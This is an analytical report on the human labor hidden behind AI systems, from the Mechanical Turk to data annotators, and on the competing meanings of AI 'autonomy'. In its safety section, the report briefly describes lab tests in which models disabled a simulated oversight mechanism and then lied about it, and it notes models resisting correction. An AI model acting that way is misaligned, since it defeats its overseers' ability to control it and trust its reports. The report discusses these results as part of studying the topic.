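# Hidden human labor behind AI and what it shows about AI autonomy

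## The people behind AI systems and the argument built on them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that appear to work alone usually rely on human workers. Some label photographs or write sample answers before a system is released, and others check its output afterwards. In some products, a person does the job that customers believe software is doing. Some labor scholars conclude from this that AI autonomy is a fiction. Whether that follows depends on which workers are meant and what they are doing when the system acts.

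Two chess machines show the difference between operating a machine and building one. In 1770 the Hungarian inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen presented the Mechanical Turk at Schönbrunn Palace in Vienna. It was a life-sized figure in Ottoman robes, seated at a cabinet, that seemed to play chess by clockwork, but a skilled player inside the cabinet chose every move. A 1984 reconstruction uses a chess computer instead of a person. People wrote its program, but nobody picks its moves during a game. The language models behind today's chatbots resemble the reconstruction, except that people trained them instead of writing rules for them to follow. Kempelen's machine couldn't play without the person inside, but a language model can keep answering after the people who trained it leave, as long as someone keeps the servers running.

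### From the chess cabinet to Amazon's marketplace

Kempelen began each show by opening the cabinet. Spectators could see gears and, through them, the far side. But the machinery filled only about a third of the cabinet's depth, and the hidden player slid along on a movable seat as Kempelen opened the doors in turn. Each chess piece held a magnet that attracted a small magnet hanging on a string under its square, so the player could follow the game from below by candlelight. He repeated the moves on his own pegboard, and a linkage transferred his pointer's motion to the figure's arm. Many people suspected a hoax, but the first full explanation came only in 1857, three years after a fire destroyed the machine.

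Around 2000, Amazon had tens of thousands of duplicate web pages in its catalog, and its engineers gave up trying to write software that could find them. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Mechanical Turk Revisited*, a manager named Venky Harinarayan then patented a "hybrid machine/human computing arrangement". A central computer split the catalog into small batches, such as 100 pages of can openers, and sent each over the internet to a person who marked the duplicates. In 2005 Amazon opened the system to other businesses as Amazon Mechanical Turk, reviving the old name.

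Battelle (2005) wrote in *Amazon Mechanical Turk* that the service looked like a hoax at first glance, and reproduced Amazon's explanation of it. The service reverses the usual arrangement, in which a person gives a computer a task. A developer's software sends a person a question, such as what a photograph shows, and receives the answer in the same form as if another computer had replied. Amazon called this "artificial, artificial intelligence" and, unlike Kempelen, told its customers that people were doing the work.

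Machine-learning developers later found a second use for the same workers, labeling the examples from which a model learns. By 2018, Amazon was trying to reposition the platform as a tool for this work, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. The task could be identical for both uses, with a worker looking at a photograph, typing "dog" and earning a few cents. In the original use, the answer goes straight into a running application, which cannot proceed without it. When the answer is used for training, it goes into a training set, and the finished model later classifies photographs that the worker never sees.

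Amazon Mechanical Turk shut permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026). TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* attributes the closure to a change in the business, with specialized companies now selling human work for model training and evaluation, rather than to the end of such work. Kauffman, who began working on the platform in 2015, makes a broader claim in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026): "Behind every seemingly autonomous system are people whose labor is hidden from view." Judging this claim requires knowing which stages of building a system involve people.

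### How people make a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. It writes by selecting one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Its behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights.

Pretraining sets most of those numbers. Software feeds the model passages from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. At each position the model assigns a probability *p* to the word that actually comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the average of −log *p*, which means raising the probabilities of the actual next words. Nobody labels the data at this stage, because the text already contains the next word. The people who did the most work here wrote the articles, forum posts and code in the collection, for other purposes and mostly without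 payment from the developer. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, 2025) counts ordinary internet users among the unrecognized workers of AI more generally. For instance, someone who solves a reCAPTCHA puzzle to prove they are human also produces data for Google's image recognition and Waymo's self-driving cars.

Paid staff also work on pretraining. Engineers design the model and gather the text. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy*, an essay from March 2026, points out that human moderators help clean the text because automatic filters miss subtler kinds of harmful content. The essay also claims that the quality of this curation directly determines how well and how safely the model performs. That claim is too strong, because model size and the amount of computation also matter a great deal.

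A pretrained model continues text, so it may respond to a question with five more questions. To make the model helpful, developers hire people to write good replies to a range of prompts, then train it further on these demonstrations. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, still uses next-word prediction, but the model now imitates sentences that people wrote for this purpose.

The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward outputs that people ranked higher. Workers rank several answers to the same prompt by preference. The developer uses these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts which answers people would prefer. The language model then produces large numbers of new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Human judgment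 steers the whole process, but no person reads most of the answers generated during it. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* calls RLHF inherently human because the annotators' values and cultural biases end up in the model. This is a good point about where a model's behavior comes from, but it leaves open whether anyone needs to be present when the model is used.

Developers of the leading models now also train them on verifiable rewards, which are training signals computed by software. The model attempts a mathematics problem with a known answer, or writes a program that must pass a set of tests. A checker marks each attempt right or wrong, and training adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. People choose or write the problems, devise the tests and build the simulated workplaces in which the model practices. They don't have to demonstrate a solution or grade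 the attempts, so the model can find methods that no annotator wrote down.

Engineers turn the model into an agent by wrapping it in a program that lets it use tools. The program gives the model a task and a list of permitted commands, such as searching the web, editing a file or running code. The model outputs a command, the program executes it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model outputs the next command. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished, a limit is reached, or a person interrupts. The user sets the task and, depending on the arrangement, approves risky steps or reviews the result.

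Researchers use the term "data work" for the paid labor of producing, labeling, ranking or checking data for AI systems. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* contrasts it with "algorithmic work", the programming and model tuning that brings far better pay and nearly all the prestige. Both kinds of work shape a model's weights, but the developer usually fixes the weights before release and runs copies of the model. The annotators then have no connection to a running copy, and they affect the product again only if the developer uses new data from them in a later version.

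### Trainers, verifiers and imitators

Some workers still play a part after an AI system is released. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020), in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, sorted data work by what it does for the system. They studied France in 2017 and 2018, when small online tasks paying a few cents each were already a sizable business. They inventoried the platforms, collected 908 questionnaire responses from workers on one of them, Foule Factory, and interviewed workers, clients and platform owners.

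Preparation, the trainer's role, covers generating and annotating data. Some workers recorded themselves reading sentences aloud, or thought up five ways to ask a virtual assistant about the weather. Others circled tomatoes in pictures of salads. One of them, a 25-year-old, didn't know why anyone would want this done, while another worked out that it was for a nutrition app. More precise annotation cost clients more, from a cent or two to put an image in a category to a few dollars per image to separate every pixel into objects.

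Verification starts once the system is in use. A transcriber whom the researchers call J. spent six months on recordings from a virtual assistant already on sale, most of them between 3 and 15 seconds long. She compared each recording with the assistant's transcript, corrected the mistakes and tagged background noises that might explain them. Users did not know that she was listening. The software ran without her help, whether it worked well or badly, and her corrections were meant to keep later versions from repeating its errors.

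In impersonation, the imitator's role, people do a task in real time that a company presents as done by AI. The clearest case in the study is Julie Desk, a French start-up that sold an assistant for scheduling meetings by email. Its creators answered every request by hand for eight months, then wrote software based on the patterns they had noticed. The company said the software then got 80 percent of the work right and people corrected the rest, but an operator still had to approve every reply before it went out.

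Tubaro and colleagues class those approvals as verification, but concede that the line becomes fuzzy when people correct errors on the spot. The line matters a lot for the question of autonomy. Both jobs count as verification, but the virtual assistant would have kept answering if J. had stayed home for a week, while Julie Desk's clients would have received no replies without its operators.

The study's larger conclusion is that AI will always need such labor. The researchers draw on heteromation, Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi's name for systems that depend on low-paid or unpaid labor while the machine gets the credit. They also draw on what Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri call the paradox of automation's last mile, the idea that technological progress keeps creating leftover tasks for people. Gray and Suri also coined the term ghost work for on-demand human work hidden behind services that look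 automated. Interviews and questionnaires can establish that the three roles exist, but they are weaker evidence about the future. One of the study's technical premises is also outdated. In 2020 it described reinforcement learning as suitable only for specific domains such as games, where simulation can supply the data, but developers now routinely use it to train language models on mathematics and programming.

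### Help while the system runs

Some people support a system while it runs without secretly replacing it. Self-driving car operators employ remote assistance staff, who advise a vehicle when it requests help but do not steer or brake. In teleoperation, a distant person directly controls the machine's movements. Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People* gives the example of a food delivery robot that a young video game enthusiast might really be piloting from afar. The two arrangements can look the same to a pedestrian, but a vehicle with remote assistance still drives itself.

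Content moderation is another kind of live support. Social media companies use software to flag suspect posts, but it often misjudges satire, cultural nuance and intent, so human moderators decide the harder cases, and the work does them considerable psychological harm. One worker in the French study checked terrorist videos for 30 hours a week, for several weeks, after the attacks of 2015 and 2016. Moderators' decisions can also be used to train the next filter, so the same decision may keep the current system working and reduce the need for people in a later one. In hospitals, doctors do similar work more openly when they confirm or reject what diagnostic software recommends.

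### Three arguments against AI autonomy

Writers on hidden labor often treat all of this as one body of evidence. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* moves from annotators who rank a chatbot's answers to staff who assist vehicles on the road, and counts both against the idea that AI acts independently. They support different arguments:

- The impersonation argument: the system is not autonomous because people are secretly doing its task. Kempelen's Turk is the pure case, and Julie Desk in its first eight months is a modern one.
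- The continuing-dependence argument: the system is not autonomous because people must keep helping, checking or maintaining it while it runs. An example is a self-driving car that stops at a confusing roadblock until a distant employee advises it.
- The origin argument: the system is not autonomous because human labor went into making it. An example is a chatbot that is polite because thousands of rankings favored polite answers.

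Kauffman's sentence about the people behind every seemingly autonomous system could express any of the three. It is close to undeniable as a statement about origins. A charge of impersonation would need proof for each product, because finding people answering email at one start-up is very little evidence about another company. Settling such a case takes evidence of who did the task at the time, which can come from staffing data, internal messages, court filings or the testimony of former workers.

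An AI system's continuing dependence on people is a matter of degree, so the useful evidence is how often a person steps in, for what kind of problem, and what happens if nobody responds. The term "humans in the loop" leaves most of this unclear, since it covers both an operator who approves every email and an adviser who takes one call from a car in a thousand miles. The purpose of the help also matters, because a car that needs a mechanic every few months may still drive without a driver.

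Operating logs cannot settle the origin argument, because the labor it is based on ended before the logs began. Defenders and critics of the argument can agree on who labeled what and how much they were paid, but they disagree about whether those facts limit what the system can do after the workers have gone. Resolving that disagreement requires defining "autonomous" and then testing systems that run without human help.

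## How labor scholars argue that AI autonomy is an illusion

The argument that AI autonomy is an illusion comes from labor scholars, most of whom care more about wages and credit than about what machines can do. In 2014 it covered only computer systems that relied on low-paid or unpaid work by their users. By 2026 scholars were applying it to AI in general and had dropped some of the original qualifications.

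### Heteromation

The informatics professors Ekbia and Nardi introduced the idea of heteromation in their 2014 paper *Heteromation and its (dis)contents*, which described a change in how computer systems use people. Automation was meant to keep people out of a system at nearly every point. The newer systems gave critical tasks to their users and could not work without them, so people whom machines had displaced came back as cheap or unpaid helpers. In the video game League of Legends, one of the paper's cases, players reported each other's bad behavior and judged the reports, and an algorithm then chose the punishment.

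Ekbia and Nardi argue that such a system stops producing results when its users stop working, and that its owner barely pays or credits them. They conclude that the machine and its owner receive credit that belongs partly to the users. This continuing-dependence argument holds for League of Legends, because the algorithm had nothing to process without players to judge the reports.

Ekbia and Nardi's 2017 book, *Heteromation, and Other Stories of Computing and Capitalism*, moved the emphasis to money. It defines heteromation as "the extraction of economic value from low-cost or free labor" over computer networks. That covers a customer who scans her own groceries and a diner who writes a Yelp review. Yelp's readers know that people write the reviews, so a system can be heteromated in this sense without creating any illusion about a machine. Irani (2021), reviewing the book in *What is digital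 labor and how does it change us?*, also thinks its larger contribution is not the claim that automation always has people inside it. She points to its chapter on "self-service" banking kiosks in Brazil. Shopkeepers and internet café workers helped customers use the kiosks, made repairs and gave advice, and the banks shared none of the resulting value with them.

In *On the Margins of the Machine*, a paper on robots, Ekbia, Nardi and Šabanović (2015) distinguish heteromation from "mixed autonomy", in which a robot does some tasks alone and asks people for help with others, such as identifying an image. A heteromated system, they write, "is not ever actually autonomous, but always requires human mediation". One of their examples is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner whose owners have to clear the floor, block off places where it gets stuck, and rescue it when it gets stuck anyway. Another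 is PARO, a furry robotic seal for people with dementia. Observers in an American nursing home found that residents often ignored it until staff or other residents drew them in.

Both cases show that people contribute to the result, a clean floor or a calmer patient, but not that people control the machine. The Roomba steers itself around the chair legs, and the seal responds to touch with no operator. Ekbia and colleagues themselves describe PARO as "technically autonomous", so their "not ever actually autonomous" means that the robot can't achieve its purpose without help. The same is true of a dishwasher, because somebody has to load it.

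The same paper describes a pattern across computing. A company promises to automate some activity, and the technology falls short. The company then brings in users or cheap workers to fill the gap, and nobody acknowledges or rewards them. This is a useful account of what happens when a technology falls short, but it gives no reason to think that every technology will. The paper itself treats heteromation as existing alongside real automation, and accepts that in manufacturing, robots replace workers and leave only a few technicians.

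### Ghost work and the last mile

In *Ghost Work* (2019), the anthropologist Gray and the computer scientist Suri wrote about a narrower group, people who do small tasks on demand through online platforms. Their five-year study of workers in India and the United States drew on more than 200 interviews and tens of thousands of survey responses. Gray told the journalist Karen Hao that work arguably becomes ghost work when a company sells the product as having no people in the loop. By that definition, a company could turn ghost work into ordinary outsourcing by telling its customers about the workers, without changing how the software runs.

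The book's introduction describes an Uber driver who has shaved off his beard. Uber's software compares his morning selfie with the photo on file, finds a mismatch and suspends his account. A worker in Hyderabad then sees the two pictures side by side, with a timer running, and decides they show the same man. The software restores his account before his passenger reaches the car. The people are partly imagined, but Gray and Suri estimate that one in every 100 Uber pickups in the United States, or roughly 13,000 a day, depended on such a check. Estimates of this continuing dependence on human workers are rare in this literature. By the same estimate, 99 pickups in 100 went ahead without such a check.

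Tubaro and colleagues based their forecast partly on the "paradox of automation's last mile". In this paradox, engineers try to automate a task and hire people to handle the cases where the software fails. The software learns from these people's answers until it needs less help, but by then the engineers have moved on to a more ambitious task that requires people again. Social media is one of the book's examples, because nobody needed to moderate billions of posts until the platforms existed.

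Gray and Suri's argument is about the total demand for workers. It assumes that software eventually takes over particular tasks, since they describe workers moving on once they have trained a system to perform as people do. A photo-matching program could eventually run without anyone in Hyderabad while ghost work expanded elsewhere. Within a page, Gray and Suri conclude both that nobody can be sure the last mile will ever end and, more strongly, that the wish to eliminate human labor always creates new tasks for people. Their history supports the cautious claim, but the stronger one also requires the premise that people will remain better than machines at whatever new tasks turn up.

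Some of their evidence for that premise is outdated or wrong. They cited live translation and captioning as services that depend on human discernment, but software now does both without sending each request to a worker. They also played down the Go program AlphaGo Zero by describing it as steeped in the experience of its predecessor, which had studied human games, although DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero from random play and gave it no human games.

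Gray and Suri's imagery goes further than their findings. Their Harvard Business Review article, *The Humans Working Behind the AI Curtain*, compares AI to the Wizard of Oz, who turns out to be a man pulling levers. The comparison suggests a human posing as a machine, but their book mostly describes software that does the bulk of the work and requests human help when it can't proceed.

### Crediting the machine

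Other scholars ask why people believe in machine autonomy. The writer Astra Taylor (2018) coined the word "fauxtomation" in *The Automation Charade* after watching a promotional video from McDonald's. Fast-food workers had been striking for higher pay, and a former chief executive of the company presented its new ordering kiosks as proof that the workers were pricing themselves out of a job. Taylor saw customers doing the work of order-taking themselves, without pay, while employees carried meals to the tables.

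She argues that when companies call this automation, people conclude that human work has no value and that machines are smarter than they really are. She takes the first point from socialist feminism, which has long studied how economies depend on housework that isn't counted as work. Antonio Casilli draws on the same tradition when he includes ordinary internet users among AI's unrecognized workers. The kiosk is an example of a company passing work to its customers. It doesn't fit any of the three arguments against autonomy well, because nobody thought it was acting independently.

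Taylor comes closer to a claim about AI when she discusses content moderation. She says that social media feeds are kept clean by people who look at violent and sexual images all day, rather than by algorithms. Gray and Suri say that software removes what it can and people judge the rest. Taylor's version is close to an impersonation argument, while theirs is about continuing dependence. Theirs is the better description, since the platforms do use automatic filters. But Taylor calls automation "both a reality and an ideology" in the same essay, so she doesn't think it is fake in general.

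Technology companies had more photos, videos and songs than their software could sort, and Lilly Irani describes how Amazon Mechanical Turk let them use people as if they were part of the computer. In her 2021 review, she adds that this revived a division of labor from the early days of computing, when scientists became famous and the human "computers" who worked for them did not. Irani is concerned with who gets recognized as the author of a result. When a worker's answer goes straight into a running application, that is also evidence that the application still depends on people, but her argument about credit does not rely on this point about autonomy.

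The anthropologist Lucy Suchman makes the most philosophical version of the argument in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007). She argues that whether a machine seems to act by itself depends on where people draw the boundary around it. Ekbia and colleagues borrow her discussion of Kismet, a robot with an infant-like appearance that seemed to respond socially to visitors. In a demonstration, the audience sees only the robot. If the boundary also includes the researchers and students who built it and arranged the encounter, the social skill looks like an achievement of the whole laboratory. As Irani recounts, Suchman calls the effect of leaving those people out a kind of enchantment and asks scholars to dispel it.

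This is an origin argument, and a careful one because it is about how observers assign credit. But it supports the claim that autonomy is an illusion less than later writers suppose. If agency depends on where someone draws the line, then drawing it around the laboratory is also a choice. Historians of technology have good reasons to draw it there, but someone deciding whether to leave a machine running unattended has good reasons to draw it around the machine.

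### The argument in 2025 and 2026

David Nemer and André Sobral extended heteromation to AI as a whole. Nemer and Sobral (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as heteromation*, object to the widespread story that AI is autonomous, intelligent and self-sufficient. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems rely heavily on people who moderate content, annotate data and check facts.
2. Platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Appen organize this work and hide it from users.
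3. So these systems are not fully automated, and their apparent intelligence is an illusion.

Labor scholars are right that a service that sends doubtful posts to human moderators is not fully automated, but their premises don't support their other claim, that the software's own abilities are illusory. A program can sort most posts correctly no matter who labeled the examples it learned from.

Harvard's Berkman Klein Center chose a passage from the article in which Nemer and Sobral write that labor "does not merely supplement automation; it animates it". The verb "animates" covers all three arguments. It can mean impersonation, as when a puppeteer moves a puppet, or continuing dependence, as when moderators keep a platform usable from day to day. Annotators animate a model only in the sense that it would never have existed without them. Nemer and Sobral add that labor gives AI systems their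 meaning, data and utility, a list that also combines work done before release with work done afterwards.

The same problem appears more concretely in *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy*, by Uma Rani and Morgan Williams of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labor standards. They begin by calling AI "a system of heteromation", extending to the whole field a term that Ekbia and Nardi used for some systems. On self-driving cars, they cite two kinds of work: labeling images of pedestrians and road signs, and remotely assisting cars on the road. They treat the two together as "proving that 'full' autonomy is still deeply dependent on human intervention".

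Only the remote assistants intervene while a car is driving. Their work could show that the car isn't fully autonomous, depending on how often it needs them. But counting the labelers too makes the car look much more dependent on people than live help alone would.

Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, a 2026 essay published by the Social Science Research Council, puts the argument most boldly, concluding that machine autonomy is "not a real feature" but "a performance". Its author spent a year inside a robotics lab. The conclusion is right for the essay's first examples, demonstrations in which hidden operators steered humanoid robots. But the essay also applies it to engineers who repaired a robot between experiments and to remote staff who respond to requests for help from Waymo's self-driving cars, and neither group does the machine's task for it as the hidden operators did.

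Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, shows how easily the arguments merge even when the facts are clear. Human operators controlled the robots that served drinks at a company event in October 2024. Tesla also pays people to wear motion-capture suits and repeat gestures for the robot to learn. *AI's AURA* (Vora and Atanasoski, 2026) treats the two practices as parts of one technique for producing "the appearance of agency". That description fits the event, where the robots had little agency of their own. The motion-capture work may instead help produce real agency, because if the training succeeds, later robots will be able to make those movements without an operator.

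### What the scholars want

Much of this literature does not depend on its claims about autonomy. Nardi and Ekbia (2017), in *Automation and Heteromation*, call the contest between AI and people "a false battle". They want economists to stop arguing about when AI will arrive and ask why workers on Mechanical Turk earn about two dollars an hour. Ekbia and Nardi (2018), in *From Form to Content*, praise algorithms that find new uses for existing drugs and expect Uber to replace its drivers with automated vehicles, so they do not think automation is always a sham. According to the summary of *Automation Is a Myth*, the myth is that automated technologies will take over all work, everywhere, in the same way, not that such technologies exist.

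Surveys by Rani and Williams's organization in 2022 and 2023 found that Indian data workers earned $2.20 an hour at outsourcing companies and $3.90 on online task platforms. Kenyan workers earned $1.10 an hour in both settings. More than half of the Indian workers had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Rani and Williams want AI companies to disclose where their training data comes from and accept independent audits of working conditions. They also want legal limits on moderators' exposure to traumatic material, with mental health support that continues for at least two years after the job ends.

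They have a good argument for these measures that holds even if AI is autonomous. Low pay and tight quotas push annotators to work fast, which produces bad labels. The errors can spread through a system until a hospital's diagnostic software misses a disease, a problem researchers call a data cascade. If anything, this matters more when the software is autonomous, because there is no doctor checking every result who might catch the mistake.

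The argument about responsibility in *Behind the Curtain* can be separated from autonomy in the same way. The Just Tech piece warns that when people see a machine as an independent agent, they blame it for an accident instead of the company. This is a reasonable worry about public relations and perhaps about juries. But a legislature can hold a company liable even if its machine acts alone and the public sees it that way, just as the law often holds employers liable for what their employees do.

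### From labor conditions to AI risk

Some writers use the hidden workforce to answer people who fear AI. Gray and Suri name Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking among the prominent people alarmed by AI, and reply that "AI is simply not as smart as most people hope or fear". They support this with examples of tasks that software could not do in 2019. Because their argument is about what software can do, it weakens as software improves.

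*The Fallacy of Autonomous AI* (2024), a paper from a technology ethics conference, raises a more permanent objection. It argues that machines are extensions of human thought because they run on code that people write, so any threat from AI cannot come from machines that think for themselves. Calling them autonomous, it argues, only hides the people who use them. This is the origin argument without labor statistics. The premise that people write the code fits a traditional chess program better than a language model, because nobody writes a language model's weights.

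The labor-based version of the argument reached a wider audience in 2022, when Adrienne Williams, Milagros Miceli and Timnit Gebru published *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* in Noema magazine. They contrasted popular stories about sentient machines that turn on humanity with the millions of underpaid people who label data, moderate content and work under automated surveillance. They argued that supporting these workers' efforts to organize should be central to AI ethics.

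In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter warned that nonhuman minds might eventually outsmart and replace people. Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known 2021 paper comparing language models to "stochastic parrots", replied within days. They described powerful digital minds as imaginary and said that the harms of AI, such as exploited workers and data taken without consent, come from the people and companies that build and deploy it. Bender has also criticized the field's name. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry, Bender (2026) describes it as a marketing term from the start, which the organizers of a 1956 summer workshop chose partly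 to appeal to a funder.

The reply to the pause letter argues that current harms to workers should take priority and that dangerous autonomous systems are imaginary. The first claim is defensible whatever AI turns out to be capable of, because a moderator in Nairobi needs medical care now. But the existence of underpaid workers doesn't establish whether the second claim is true.

How reassuring hidden labor is about AI risk depends on what the workers do. If people secretly operate a product, any danger comes from them and their employer, not from an independent machine. If a system soon stalls without live human help, its operators can stop it by withdrawing that help, and the danger depends on what it can do before it stalls. Annotators who finished their work before a system's release can't stop it by withdrawing their labor.

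## What "autonomy" means in labor critiques and in AI safety

Labor scholars and AI safety researchers use "autonomy" for at least seven properties, and a system can have one of them while completely lacking another. For example, a coding agent can work on a program all night while its user sleeps, but it runs on electricity from plants that people operate, learned to program partly from code that people wrote, and is doing a job that somebody gave it. A labor scholar could call this agent dependent and a safety researcher could call it autonomous without disagreeing about the facts.

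### Working alone and having permission to

Operational autonomy is how long a system works without a person stepping in, and how hard a task it can handle that way. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) traces this sense to robotics, where an autonomous machine can run "without a human operator for a protracted period of time". Yoshua Bengio, a chair of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, uses the word in the same sense when he warns that more autonomy "means less oversight". According to *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, he said that agents can now work on a problem for hours or days. To test for operational autonomy, someone sets the system a task, leaves it alone and records when a person has to intervene. The difficulty of the task matters as much as the time, because even a simple device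 like a thermostat can run for years without intervention.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy slightly differently, as how far the developer designed the agent to work without its user. Their example is an agent whose user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy. The agent has the same model and tools at all five levels, so the scale measures what its developer permits, not how capable it is. At level 1 the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. At level 2 they divide the work between them. At level 3 the agent plans and does the research, and consults the user for feedback. At level 4 it turns to the user only when it can't get past an obstacle, and at level 5 the user just observes.

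*The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) calls this kind of freedom from outside control self-directedness. The test for it is to list what a system may do without asking anyone. NASA's early Mars rovers could have done more alone than NASA allowed, but a mistake would have been very expensive, so a large team of engineers micromanaged them. People can also give a machine more freedom than it can handle, as when a coding agent with permission to work all night gets stuck after ten minutes.

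Talk of "full" autonomy tends to blur the two. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, repeats a 2025 claim that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. But anyone who gives a coding agent every permission and leaves it running unattended has a level 5 agent on Feng and colleagues' scale, so the claim must rely on a stronger meaning of "fully autonomous". The survey also covers a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues that names its levels after the AI's role instead of the user's. A "consultant" on that scale is an AI that helps only when a person calls on it, while on Feng and colleagues' scale it is a person who advises an agent that does most of the work.

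Bradshaw and colleagues think it is a mistake to rank whole systems by level of autonomy. They cite a US Defense Science Board task force that advised the military to stop debating such levels. A mission involves many functions at once, and people and machines can share each one differently. For example, a drone might hold its altitude by itself while a pilot chooses where it goes.

### Keeping itself going

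Bradshaw and colleagues contrast self-directedness with self-sufficiency, an entity's ability to take care of itself. The French word *autonome* has this sense when it describes a person who can live independently. But they also credit a thermostat with admirable self-sufficiency at its limited task. A thermostat can't replace its own battery, so in that case they mean competence. To keep the two meanings separate, this report uses "self-sufficiency" only for a system's ability to keep going without people supplying energy, repair, hardware or data.

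In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed a test of AI self-sufficiency in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. A population of AI systems passes if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would need robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house its chips. To grow, it would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. No current system is close to passing. The result also depends on what people have built, because an AI that could run a power station would still fail if nobody had given it the robots to do so.

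Biologists and some researchers in artificial life define autonomy more strictly. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, distinguish behavioral autonomy, which concerns how a system interacts with its surroundings, from constitutive autonomy, which concerns how it comes to exist as a distinct thing. A system has constitutive autonomy if its own activity creates and maintains it, as a living cell does by continually rebuilding the chemical network that produces its parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. No robot in 2007 met this standard, and a coding agent today doesn't either, because engineers decide what belongs to the agent and its operation does nothing to produce its chips. The biologist Francisco Varela considered this property all-or-nothing, while other researchers allow degrees. Cotra's self-sufficient population might meet the standard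 as a whole, since its factories and robots would reproduce one another, but a single model within it would not.

### Whose knowledge and whose goals

The definition closest to the origin argument comes from *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used AI textbook. An agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of what it perceives. The chapter illustrates this with two insects. A dung beetle digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. A female sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow and goes in to check the burrow. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back and checks again, and she will do this dozens of times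 without learning.

As these cases show, one can test for autonomy by breaking an assumption that the designer built in and seeing whether the system adjusts. A coding agent that runs a program, reads an unexpected error message and tries another approach has some autonomy in this sense. Its knowledge of programming still comes from training, and it is unclear how much of that knowledge counts as the designer's, since no designer wrote most of it down. Russell and Norvig don't require an agent to start without knowledge, because it would then have to act at random. They compare built-in knowledge to the reflexes that keep a young animal alive until it can learn for itself. So an agent can depend entirely on people at first and later become autonomous in Russell and Norvig's sense.

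In moral philosophy, autonomy usually means choosing one's own ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes it as living by reasons and motives that are one's own, not produced by manipulation or other distorting forces. A test for this in an AI system would look for an aim that the system adopted for its own reasons and would keep after considering where the aim came from. There is no agreed way to run this test on a machine, and philosophers disagree about whether an aim's history matters at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies this sense of autonomy to people, in a chapter on how chatbots might weaken users' capacity for "self-rule", but uses a more operational sense for machines.

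An AI system can have a goal that its developers did not intend without having chosen that goal itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The researchers did not want this, but it would be odd to say that the agent had decided for itself what to value.

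Safety researchers also use "autonomy" to mean resisting correction. They test for it by telling a system to stop or change its goal and seeing whether it obeys or tries to get around the order. In laboratory versions of this test, some models that were told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. The researchers had supplied the goal, so even this behavior doesn't require a system to have goals of its own.

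A machine can have some of these properties without others, as four examples show. In these examples, the chess program is an ordinary one running on a computer, and a person steers the robot throughout.

| Sense | Thermostat | Chess program | Remotely piloted robot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational autonomy | Years, on a trivial task | A whole game, hard but narrow | None | Hours or days, on hard and varied tasks |
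| Self-directedness | High within its setting | High within the rules | None | Depends on its permissions |
| Self-sufficiency | None | None | None | None |
| Independence from designer's knowledge | None | Low if people wrote its strategy, higher if it learned by playing itself | None, as the pilot does the adapting | Partial |
| Choosing its own ends | No | No | No | Not shown, though it may pursue unintended goals |
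| Constitutive autonomy | No | No | No | No |
| Resisting correction | No | No | No | Usually no, but models have done so in tests |

A single scale from "dependent" to "autonomous" has no sensible place for a coding agent or a dung beetle. The coding agent has among the highest operational autonomy of any machine but no self-sufficiency. The dung beetle is nearly the opposite, since it feeds itself, maintains its own body and needs no human help, but can't cope when its ball of dung goes missing.

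### How labor scholars change the meaning

Ekbia and colleagues compare robots with the machines in Philip K. Dick's 1955 science fiction story "Autofac", which start rebuilding a ruined factory after a war and pursue their own projects. Dick's machines are self-sufficient and seem to choose their own ends. Ekbia and colleagues conclude that today's "autonomous" technologies are far from this. That is true, but a robot that is neither self-sufficient nor able to choose its own ends can still do a day's work without supervision.

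Only part of the paper's evidence about the Roomba concerns operational autonomy. An owner who frees the robot from under a shelf intervenes during the task, but one who moves a chair before the robot starts only prepares the room.

The wider argument about AI often has this form:

1. An autonomous system doesn't need people.
2. This system needs annotators to make it and technicians to maintain it.
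3. So this system isn't autonomous.

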